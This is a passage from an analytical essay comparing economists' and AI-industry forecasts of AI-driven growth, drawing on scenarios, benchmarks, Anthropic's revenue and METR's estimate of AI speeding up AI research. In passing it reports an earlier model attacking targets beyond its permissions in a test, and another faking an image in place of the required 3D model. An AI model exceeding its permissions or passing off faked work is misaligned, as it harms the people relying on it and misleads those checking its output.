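The share profitable to automate is an imperfect proxy for diffusion, since a firm may take years to automate a task even when doing so would be profitable. Using Aghion and Bunel's 50% for this share would have raised Acemoglu's forecast from 0.66% to 1.4%. Using their figure for exposed tasks alone would have raised it to 2.0%. In proportional terms, diffusion accounts for about a third of the tenfold difference between the forecasts, and the share of tasks exposed to AI accounts for almost half. The difference therefore comes more from assumptions about what AI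 can do than from assumptions about how widely firms will use it.

Two years later, Acemoglu's forecast looks too low. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic, estimate that by mid-2026 AI affected 14% of the economy's tasks, measured by wages, and that people used it about 10% of the times they did those tasks. They put the gain from each use at 0.30 to 0.45 in logarithms, or about 35–57%. With labour at 60% of income, the formula gives

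0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × (0.30 to 0.45) = 0.25% to 0.38%.

This figure is already about half of what Acemoglu forecast for the whole decade. It is an estimate from assumed inputs, not a measurement of productivity, but AI use would have to almost stop growing for his total to be right. Aghion and Bunel's forecast is still possible, but the figure would have to grow roughly twentyfold by 2034 to reach it.

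Faster diffusion would raise the estimates. TIME reports another Anthropic estimate that existing models would add 1.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity (TFP) growth if they reached full diffusion within a decade.

### When labour stops being the limit

Growth theory allows for much faster growth. In an ordinary economy, each extra machine adds less output than the last because there are too few people to work with the machines. If capital earns 40% of income and the number of workers stays the same, doubling the machines raises output by only about 32%. If machines can do all the work, doubling them doubles output, including the output of further machines. In their review of the theory, Trammell and Korinek describe this as capital that can "self-replicate".

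The growth rate of such a fully automated economy is

(share of output invested / capital per unit of yearly output) − depreciation.

Korinek and colleagues assume that capital today is worth about 3.5 years of output and loses 5% of its value a year. At those values, an economy that invested a quarter of its output would grow 2.1% a year, even if it needed no human labour. If capital worth one year of output were enough, the economy would grow 20% a year. Full automation would therefore produce explosive growth only if machines were cheap compared with what they produce, or if investment were very high.

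*The AI Industrial Explosion* uses US data on which industries supply which to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. It estimates that the economy could double in about a year, with no other improvement in technology, if it concentrated on the sectors most important for reproducing itself. This is an upper limit set by physical production, and an economy that also had to produce what people want to consume would grow more slowly.

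Epoch AI, a research group, found that annual growth in its model could exceed 20% with only 30% of tasks automated, but growth above 30% required automating 50–70% of tasks. Under the simple bottleneck formula, automating 30% of the work raises output by at most 43%, which is about two years of growth at 20%. Rapid growth is therefore possible well before full automation, but it can last only if AI keeps automating more tasks or something else, such as the stock of machines, also grows quickly.

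Moll and Imas agree that a standard textbook model can produce explosive growth with parameter values that look harmless, but they doubt that the real economy will meet the model's assumptions soon.

### Anthropic's scenarios

Korinek and colleagues calculate how the US economy would look by the start of 2030 under three scenarios for AI, to which they attach no probabilities. Jones, known for his work on weak links, is a coauthor. Their model sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) at 0.5, so unautomated tasks limit output. The model confines AI to cognitive work and leaves out advances in robotics.

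| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people or firms use AI for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain per use | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| TFP compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

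Annual GDP growth reaches double digits only in the extreme scenario. In that scenario, GDP is 40% higher in 2030 than in mid-2026, an average increase of about 10% a year, so growth must pass 10% around 2028. The three scenarios barely differ before the end of 2027, so current GDP figures can't show which one is coming true.

All three scenarios start from 10% use in mid-2026 and follow a logistic curve. The rise to 60% in the extreme scenario implies that use would take about six years to go from 10% to 90%, half as long as cars took to replace horses. The substantial scenario implies about nine years and the modest one about 19. The extreme scenario also assumes that AI does 90% of its work without a person and creates no new tasks for people. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* says this scenario would probably require both AI that improves itself and fast adoption.

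GDP rises much more than TFP because high returns attract investment. In the extreme scenario, the country has 56% more capital than it would without AI. Korinek and colleagues assume that capital responds more strongly than past saving would suggest, because investors around the world can finance data centres and builders can finish them in a year or two. With a weaker response, GDP would be 21% rather than 32% higher than without AI. Shortages of electricity or chips could therefore slow growth even if firms were eager to use AI.

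These results weaken Moll and Imas's claim that all five of their conditions must hold. In the extreme scenario, growth exceeds 15% even though physical work remains unautomated and AI's effect on research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. Unautomated work limits how far output can rise, but if AI spreads fast enough, most of the rise can happen within a few years. This burst would have to end once AI had taken over most cognitive work, unless robots or faster research sustained growth.

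The model may also overestimate or underestimate growth. It leaves out financial crises and shortages of demand, which could slow growth. More than one outside reviewer thought it might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Some reviewers regarded the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. Moll and Acemoglu were among the economists who commented on a draft, but Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions.

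### Forecasts of explosive growth

Published forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth vary widely. Tom Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) collects them, beginning with a 2023 Goldman Sachs estimate that AI would add 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. According to Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), nearly all the economists in this collection expect an effect below 3 points, while people in the AI industry expect much more, in some cases as much as 30.

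Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) set out much of the case for the high figures. It defined explosive growth as world growth of more than 30% a year and considered whether this would occur by 2100. Growth in rich countries has been steady for 150 years, but world growth has accelerated greatly over the past 10,000. In Davidson's account, higher output once supported more people, who had more ideas, until richer families began having fewer children. AI could restart this process by taking the place of the additional people.

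The economist Ben Jones, who reviewed Davidson's work, replied that as technologies improve, "the more we are left struggling with what those technologies don't do", according to Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*. Davidson's historical argument makes explosive growth conceivable this century, but it is of very little use for predicting growth in 2031.

Discussion has not narrowed the disagreement. In a 2022 tournament that Asterisk describes, the median AI expert gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. The median for superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, was 5%. Both groups then read each other's arguments, with prizes for predicting the other side's answers. Afterward, the experts' median was still 25%, and the superforecasters' had fallen to 2.5%. In a later project, 22 people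 with opposing views each spent 20 to 80 hours on the other side's arguments, and their views did not converge either.

Moll's bet on US growth through 2033 tests only part of what he and Imas believe. Under the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill wins if real GDP per person rises at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Moll would win if growth stayed at 2%, but also if it reached 12%, which would prove him wrong about double-digit growth. Imas is not a party to the bet. Moll risks $40,000 to win $10,000, so he breaks even if the probability of explosive growth is 20%. Someone who thought the chance was 15% could accept those terms, so the stake doesn't show that Moll considers explosive growth extremely unlikely.

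## The view that missing abilities, not slow adoption, explain the delay

Economists who expect bottlenecks ask what happens to output while AI can't do some of the economy's tasks. Patel sees the same problem inside ordinary firms, which he thinks make little use of AI because, except in coding, it can't yet do what their employees do. In his December 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he called the slow-diffusion explanation "cope", slang for a comforting excuse. When he put his argument to Amodei in February 2026, Amodei replied that legal and security checks slow firms down whatever the AI can do.

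### The hiring comparison

Employers pay people more than $50 trillion a year, by Patel's figure, even though hiring is a nuisance. They can't easily tell good applicants from bad ones, and a bad hire is expensive. An AI with a good employee's abilities would avoid most of this trouble. It could read a company's messages and files in minutes and share what it learned with its other copies, and an employer who liked one copy could order a thousand more. The argument runs as follows:

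1. Firms regularly bring in new people and soon get useful work from them.
2. An AI with a skilled worker's abilities would be at least as easy to bring in.
3. Firms use AI for only a small part of the work that skilled people do.
4. Today's AI therefore lacks a skilled worker's abilities.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is narrower than the slogan about cope because it applies only to an AI that could take over an employee's whole job. It implies nothing about how fast firms would adopt an AI that can do some of the job.

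Patel thinks the main missing ability is learning on the job. At a dinner he describes, a biologist mentioned having to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel thought this missed the point, because a few corrections are enough for an employee to learn how a particular laboratory prepares its slides, and nobody would pay for a separate training programme for every such small task. He also took AI companies' spending on practice environments for web browsers and spreadsheets as a sign that their models could not learn to use these tools on the job.

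Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whom Patel quotes, compares AI with skilled and enterprising immigrants, who find work or start businesses without waiting for the economy to reorganise around them. A commenter on the essay *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI* argued that people who compare AI with earlier technologies will expect it to take decades to integrate, while those who compare it with such immigrants will expect years, months or even weeks. The commenter thought that no existing AI could do what these immigrants do, and that an AI that could would need a new kind of learning algorithm.

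The comparison with founders goes further than Patel's, since an AI that could run its own business would not need an existing firm to hire it. But founders still need customers, money and often a licence. Another commenter doubted that most immigrants integrate so quickly, since they may find odd jobs within weeks but very few soon run an important desk at an investment bank.

Cowen describes AI as if "some Star Trek technology fell into our backyard" and people had to work out how to combine it with what they already do. He rejects the idea that it is simply extra labour. In the discussion of his post *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, Byrnes answers that economists are used to thinking of machines as tools, whereas sufficiently general AIs would resemble a growing population that both produces and buys more.

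The two sides may be describing different kinds of AI. A tool that assists workers spreads only as fast as they learn to use it, but an AI that replaces them can take over at once. For example, the owner of Gwern.net had been asking artists about the price of decorative initials, and stopped the night image generators became good enough. But this was one person buying something easy to judge by eye, and a bad result would not have led to a lawsuit.

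### Testing the premises

Hiring is easier than it looks because employers can rely on degrees, references, contracts, probation periods and managers who know roughly what to expect of a new colleague. They have few equivalents for AI. Most new employees also fill a position that somebody else has left. If 15% of positions fell vacant each year and firms brought in AI only for those, 56% of the original positions would have fallen vacant at least once after five years. Even a perfect substitute for workers could therefore take years to spread, unless firms dismissed people or new competitors started without human staff.

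An AI also carries risks that a new employee does not. A thousand copies of a model can all make the same mistake, while a bad hire does damage in only one job. A doctor or engineer who has to sign for an AI's work remains liable for it and will want to check it. Letting an AI read every message and file also means that a faulty or hijacked system can read them all.

Some of this caution is a response to faults in the models, which supports Patel's view. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol attacked something other than its authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. A firm that refused to give the older model access to its systems may have been waiting for an ability the model lacked, even if its managers called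 the problem compliance.

Part of Patel's evidence that firms use little AI is his estimate that AI companies' revenue is about 10,000 times smaller than the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn. This overstates the gap, which was a few thousand times at most, because Amodei told him that Anthropic alone had about $10 billion in annualised revenue at the start of 2026. Revenue is also a poor measure of use when the price is low. If an AI does $100 worth of human work for $5, its maker's revenue understates its contribution twentyfold.

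The hiring comparison is weakest for an AI that can do only 90% of a job, because a firm can't use it as it would a new hire. If the remaining tenth is predictable, one person can finish the work of ten AIs. If it is unpredictable, people have to check everything, as Narayanan points out about unreliable agents. The firm then has to decide who checks what and redesign the work accordingly. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this slow reorganisation, but here a missing ability makes it necessary.

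### What the dispute changes in a forecast

A missing ability can arrive in a single release, but slow adoption continues after the technology improves. Suppose an AI good enough for most office work comes out in 2028, when firms use AI for 10% of that work. If the share follows a curve that takes 12 years to go from 10% to 90%, it reaches 25% by 2031. If missing abilities had been the main obstacle and the same rise takes five years, it reaches 61%. But if the necessary ability arrives in 2032 instead of 2028, the share may hardly have moved by 2031.

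If missing abilities explain the delay, a five-year forecast is less certain in both directions. Past adoption is also a worse guide, because a firm may use an AI that is almost good enough as little as one that is far from good enough.

AI use could still grow smoothly if AI became able to do different tasks at different times. Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task from a test based on its own work because Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. If AI becomes able to do thousands of such tasks over ten years, total use will look much like an ordinary adoption curve, even if every firm adopts AI for each task immediately.

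### Tests built from paid work

Tests that resemble real jobs should show how much ability is missing. Brand and Burnham (2026) compare three such tests in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by | OpenAI | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Mercor |
| Tasks | 1,320, which experts wrote for 44 occupations | 240 real freelance projects | 480 in banking, consulting and corporate law |
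| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Who judges the result | Experts, against a professional's work | Experts, against a professional's work | An AI, against a list of facts |
| Best score in February 2026 | 74% | 4% | 30% |

The 74% on GDPval is the share of comparisons in which experts judged GPT-5.2 Pro's work at least as good as the professional's. Typical tasks include preparing a quote for medical equipment and answering a question about a pension plan. The instructions contain everything the worker needs that isn't on the web, and nobody changes the request halfway through. GDPval therefore leaves out much of what makes an office job difficult, such as finding out what the client wants.

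An independent version, GDPval-AA, still ranks new models. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* gives Claude Opus 5 a rating of 1861 in mid-2026. These ratings compare models with each other, so they can't show how close any model is to a professional.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on projects that clients paid freelancers to do, including architectural drawings, animated advertisements and product designs. Half took the freelancer less than about 11.5 hours and cost less than $200, according to Scale AI, though a few very large projects raise the average. When the test came out in late 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5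 and GPT-6 Astra (cited in Hinchcliffe 2026, *The Looming Labor Cliff*).

Better test conditions explain some of the increase. The first agents had one hour and little professional software, while later ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 applications and a second AI that criticised each draft. But Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after the testers had extended the time and added software, so most of the later improvement probably came from the models and the critic.

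The rise in the success rate over four months could make AI cheaper than freelancers, before counting the cost of checking the results. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. If it had used the full amount every time, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, while clients had paid the freelancers about $600 on average. At Fable 5.2's success rate and the same budget, the cost would be about $360.

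That checking is still hard to automate. An AI judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom that should have been produced from a 3D model. The model was misshapen, but a judge has to open it to notice. The test also favours work that people can assess by looking or listening, and it leaves out most of the conversation between freelancer and client.

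*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, reports that before their release the two models helped the company's engineers complete software migrations (moves of programs to new systems) that would otherwise have been infeasible. Engineers were still involved, so this is evidence that the models are very useful assistants, not that they can replace an employee.

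Epoch AI's test comes closest to measuring whether an employer would keep the AI. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes how staff gave six models 11 tasks from Epoch's own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that the newest models did not meet the standard either. Epoch is a small research organisation, so its tasks provide little evidence about, for example, accounting or sales. Popular models scored below 25% in a broader test at the University of California, Berkeley, covering more than 50 industries, according to The College Fix's *‘Far from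 human level’* (2026), but that was in July.

These results support Patel's claim that important abilities are missing, but they do not show that firms already use the abilities AI has. Clients could have had AI do some of the Remote Labor Index projects in July, but the test does not measure how many did.

Freelance work is a good test of this view, because clients can hire within days and without a personnel department. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, finds that demand is shifting between kinds of work and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and take more hours. So far, AI is also creating work for freelancers. If missing abilities are the main obstacle, the jump from 4% to 41% in nine months should lead to much more replacement in this market during 2027.

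### Long tasks and learning on the job

Small errors add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake only 67% of the time, if the errors are independent and it can't correct them. At 99.8% per step, it will succeed 96% of the time. A modest improvement in reliability can therefore make an agent useful quite suddenly.

However, how long a task takes people is not a good guide to how hard it is for AI across all kinds of work. On the Remote Labor Index, models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They took minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. So even if AI can finish tasks of a certain length, a forecaster can't assume that it will soon do every job made up of shorter ones.

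ORGWorld tests whether agents can complete a simulated nine-hour workday while handling changing duties and following the organisation's rules. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of its days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. An employee who failed three days in ten, as Fable 5.2 did, would probably not keep the job. But the gap between models suggests that a firm could get a very different result by changing supplier.

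The evidence on models' ability to learn is mixed. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5's widest lead over other models was on a test of learning in unfamiliar environments. OpenAI has given GPT-6 Astra a way to keep notes during long coding jobs and search its earlier work, so it can look up why an earlier repair failed. But good taste is harder to record in notes than a fact or an instruction. When Epoch's staff gave Fable 5.1 many examples of their graphic style, it still produced a cluttered chart where their designer made a simple one.

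AI may have improved at programming early because existing code already contains much of what a new colleague would need to learn. Patel doubts that many other jobs have such a record. He has spent years trying to get language models to pick the best clips from his interview transcripts, and rates their work at about seven out of ten. A human assistant who started at that level would improve with feedback.

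By November 2026, Patel had shortened his timeline and expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. He still thinks current models are worse than people at almost everything. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, notes that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". The Remote Labor Index includes video projects, so it covers part of that job. But it gives each agent a single commission, while Patel values the six months an editor spends learning what he and his audience like.

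## The view that AI will spread faster than any earlier technology

Amodei thinks AI could soon do the video editor's job. An AI that used a computer as well as a person does could study Patel's earlier interviews, read listeners' comments on them, review the edit history and ask the staff questions. In February 2026, he told Patel there was about a 50% chance of having such a system within one to three years and a 90% chance within ten. He calls it a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning AI that matches Nobel Prize winners and can use any software people use.

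Amodei describes exponential growth in what models can do, followed by a second exponential in their spread through the economy. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he thinks diffusion adds its own delay, but he expects that delay to last months or a few years, while they expect decades. He rejects both the idea that slow diffusion makes AI progress unimportant and the idea that self-improving AI would transform everything at once. He guesses that the economy may grow by 10–20% a year, and finds it hard to imagine that AI companies won't be earning trillions of dollars before 2030.

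### Why AI might spread quickly

An improved AI model can reach all existing customers on the day of its release, because they use it through computers and internet connections they already have. Factories that wanted electric power had to wait for cables and buy motors. The AI supplier still needs data centres, however. By Amodei's rough figures, the industry is building 10–15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026, and that amount will grow about threefold each year, reaching perhaps 300 gigawatts in 2029. If a gigawatt always served the same amount of work, threefold yearly growth would allow 27 times as much use after three years. That is very fast for physical infrastructure, but slower than the tenfold yearly growth in Anthropic's sales.

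People can also give AI instructions in ordinary language. An accountant who wants a program no longer has to learn a programming language or wait for the IT department. The accountant needs much less training, but must still know what to ask for and notice when the result is wrong.

AI could spread faster mainly because agents can do some of the integration themselves. Amodei gives the example of a firm that can't use an AI coding tool until an old program that checks software before release is rewritten. The AI can rewrite the program, but someone has to tell it to. Electric motors could not rebuild the factories that adopted them, so if agents become good at this work, earlier technologies will be a poor guide to how fast AI spreads. In February, Amodei considered unreliable computer use one of the things holding agents back. Scores on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, had risen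 from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in 15 months.

### How large firms adopt Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, should be easy to adopt quickly. A developer can set it up in minutes, and Amodei sees no technical reason why developers at a big company should start later than those at a start-up. But individual enthusiasts and young companies adopt each new product many months before, say, a large food distributor does.

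At the large firm, lawyers have to approve the tool, and it must pass security and compliance checks. Executives who know little about AI have to be convinced that spending perhaps $50 million on it makes sense. They have to explain the decision to managers two levels below them and plan how to give the tool to 3,000 developers. Amodei said Anthropic has such conversations every day. Some customers found the product useful enough to cut short their usual purchasing process, and large banks and drug companies were adopting it much faster than they normally adopt new technology.

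This account is useful because Anthropic would like the delays to be shorter and has no obvious reason to exaggerate them. As a seller, though, it hears mostly from interested firms. AI is also easier for a firm to adopt in programming than in most other work, because a developer can test the AI's code at once and the firm doesn't have to change what it sells. Developers who do adopt the tool use it heavily. Anthropic reports that users average 20 hours a week, and that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. A delay of many months for a programming tool is therefore probably close to the shortest that a large firm can manage, and the firm faces another delay when it wants AI to handle insurance claims or purchasing.

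### What Anthropic's revenue shows

Amodei's main evidence for a fast second curve is Anthropic's own sales. Annualized sales rose from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025. He expected growth to slow somewhat in 2026.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, came out on October 26 without third-quarter results, which an amended version added a week later. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue was $17 billion in the three months to September, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%.

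The slowdown is less dramatic than it sounds, because no company could sustain growth of 144% a quarter, which would multiply revenue 35 times in a year. Growth at the third-quarter rate would still multiply it between four and five times. Even after slowing down, Anthropic was ahead of Amodei's curve. Revenue of $17 billion a quarter is $68 billion a year, whereas a company that began 2026 at $10 billion and grew tenfold a year would have reached only about $42 billion by mid-August. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off third-quarter revenue, so customers' use grew somewhat faster than their spending.

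How long this can continue matters more for 2031 than how fast it has been. The table starts from $68 billion in mid-August 2026.

| Revenue multiplies each year by | Yearly rate at the end of 2027 | Reaches $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.6 trillion | late 2027 |
| 4.6 (third-quarter rate) | $550 billion | spring 2028 |
| 2 | $180 billion | mid-2030 |
| 1.5 | $120 billion | 2033 |

Anthropic says in its prospectus, quoted in MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), that it does not expect growth to continue at comparable rates. Every prospectus contains such warnings, but Anthropic's spending plans are cautious too. It has agreed to pay $447.5 billion for computing and infrastructure by the end of 2030, or about $105 billion a year. In a simplified example that Amodei gave Patel, $100 billion of computing a year supports $150 billion of revenue, with half of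 the computers reserved for research. At that ratio, the existing contracts would support revenue of roughly $160 billion a year. Anthropic can sign more contracts later, so this isn't a forecast, but it hasn't yet committed to buying enough computing to support trillions of dollars in revenue.

Amodei said he was cautious about spending because data centres take a year or two to build or reserve, so he has to buy capacity before he knows how much customers will want. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, quotes him as saying that if he bought enough for $1 trillion of revenue and got $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. He was fairly confident about the technology, which he had said might be one or two years away, but much less sure how long the revenue would take to follow. It might take one year or two, and he could "even stretch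 it to five years", though he doubted that. Adding the two delays gives a range from early 2028 to early 2033, so someone who accepts his whole account still can't be sure that the large revenues will come by 2031.

### Why sales can grow tenfold without moving GDP

Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold in 2025, from 0.002% to 0.02% of the world's $50 trillion in wages. By the third quarter of 2026 it had reached 0.14%. Another tenfold increase would bring it to 1.4%, which economists would notice. Steady exponential growth therefore stays too small to see in national statistics for years and then becomes large within one or two.

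Revenue also differs from GDP, which adds up the value each firm creates, meaning its sales minus what it buys from other firms. Suppose an insurer pays Anthropic $1 million to summarise claims instead of paying an outside agency the same amount. Anthropic's sales rise, the agency's fall by as much, and the insurer handles the same number of claims. GDP rises only if the agency's former staff produce something else or the insurer gets more for its money. Anthropic also passes much of its revenue to other firms. Over half of its expenses in the first nine months of 2026 went on computing and infrastructure.

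Part of Anthropic's growth may have come at its competitors' expense, so the combined revenue of the leading AI companies is a better measure of diffusion. Benjamin Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that this revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate when he wrote in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year, so the total accelerated largely because fast-growing Anthropic became a bigger part of it.

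Sales can also understate the contribution of a cheap AI. If every dollar spent on Claude saved customers three dollars of other costs, $68 billion of sales would give them a net gain of $136 billion, or about 0.3% of world wages. Revenue doesn't show whether the true ratio of savings to spending is three, ten or, for firms that are still experimenting, less than one. Its rapid growth is good evidence of adoption and heavier use, but only indirect evidence of higher output.

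### AI companies as their own first customers

An AI company faces few of the obstacles that slow AI adoption at a food distributor. Its staff built the models, need no sales contract to use them and can start before the public does. Much of their work is writing code and running experiments with measurable results. AI could therefore speed up AI research well before it changes the wider economy, and faster research would then give everyone else better AI sooner. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the company's prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic's business plan centers on using its AI models to help build better ones, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

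The laboratories already use AI more intensively than almost any customer could afford to. Patel cites OpenAI figures showing that the 10% of its researchers who used AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day each at the start of the summer of 2026 to over $7,000 by the end of August. Over 250 working days, $7,000 a day comes to $1.75 million per researcher.

It is much harder to establish how much all this speeds up research. In February, Patel asked Amodei why the company with the best coding model never gained a lasting lead. Amodei answered that coding models now gave a gain of 15–20%, but that six months earlier it had been perhaps 5%, which was too small to notice. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the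 gain in productivity. The extra code may go into longer programs, or into programs that weren't worth writing before.

Asking employees doesn't solve the problem. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that a fourfold gain would mean Anthropic found its AI as useful as having every technical employee work four times as fast without it, including in meetings. Its author thought such a gain very unlikely. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its wording, and noted that people find it hard to judge accurately how much AI speeds them up.

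Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) sorted the company's AI development work into tasks and rated how much of each AI did. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation on a six-step scale from Epoch AI, which runs from no AI to full autonomy. By August, AI led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. Leading meant that AI did most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised. More than 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI, and none of it was fully autonomous.

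Claude was therefore grading Claude's work, and the share of tasks doesn't measure how much faster research goes. As a rough estimate from the bottleneck formula, research would go 1 / (1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as fast if the 26% took no human time and staff spent the time saved on the rest.

### METR's assessment

METR measured speed more directly, by studying how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Its researchers spent eleven weeks at the company between mid-August and late October 2026, with a combined workload equal to roughly two and a half full-time employees. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test results, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

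Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR found that the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Its overall judgement was that the pace had doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

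Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure is lower because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump and otherwise no change of pace, but scores from unreleased models rule that out.

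*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and that other causes mattered more in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80% of the rise, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2, so AI made research roughly 60% faster. With METR's low and high figures of 1.3 and 3, the speed-up from AI would be about 20% and a little over 100%. The 60% estimate is several times what Amodei claimed in February.

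Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. According to METR, much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but its analysis of bottlenecks is among the parts Anthropic removed.

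The result is more credible because METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and because Anthropic's public account was, if anything, more modest than its private one. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the unpublished report. Some speed-up is now more likely than not, but its size remains very uncertain, and it applies to one company's performance on well-specified tasks.

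### Patel's argument from mathematics

A week later, Patel used METR's findings as part of a case for expecting AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. The rest of the case is an analogy with mathematics, where AI went from failing at school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years, mostly through persistence and by connecting ideas from different fields. Patel thinks these strengths will count for more in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, so a proof that nobody understands is less useful to them, whereas an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new training method works and will use one that no one can explain.

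Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, argues that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have been invented two years before its publication in 2017, because the main ingredients were already known. If useful combinations often go unnoticed in this way, an AI system that is trained on everything written and can run continuously should find many of them. Patel expects automated research to produce as much progress in a single year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6.

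Critics answer that AI research is harder to check than it looks. Cindy Wu, whom Patel quotes in his reply to objections, argues that most of the work is turning a vague goal into a measure that a system can improve without cheating. Patel replies that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also paid for a study of training from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data had contributed more than better model designs. The improvements came mainly from filtering text and generating artificial examples, which AI researchers can do without expertise in medicine or law.

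This answers Wu's objection for the parts of intelligence that such tests capture, but less well for the abilities Patel himself complains that AI lacks. Nobody has a reliable automatic score for whether an AI editor has learned his taste, so a company that improves what it can measure may be slow to improve that ability. METR's index has the same limitation.

### Computing power and the Erdil–Kokotajlo debate

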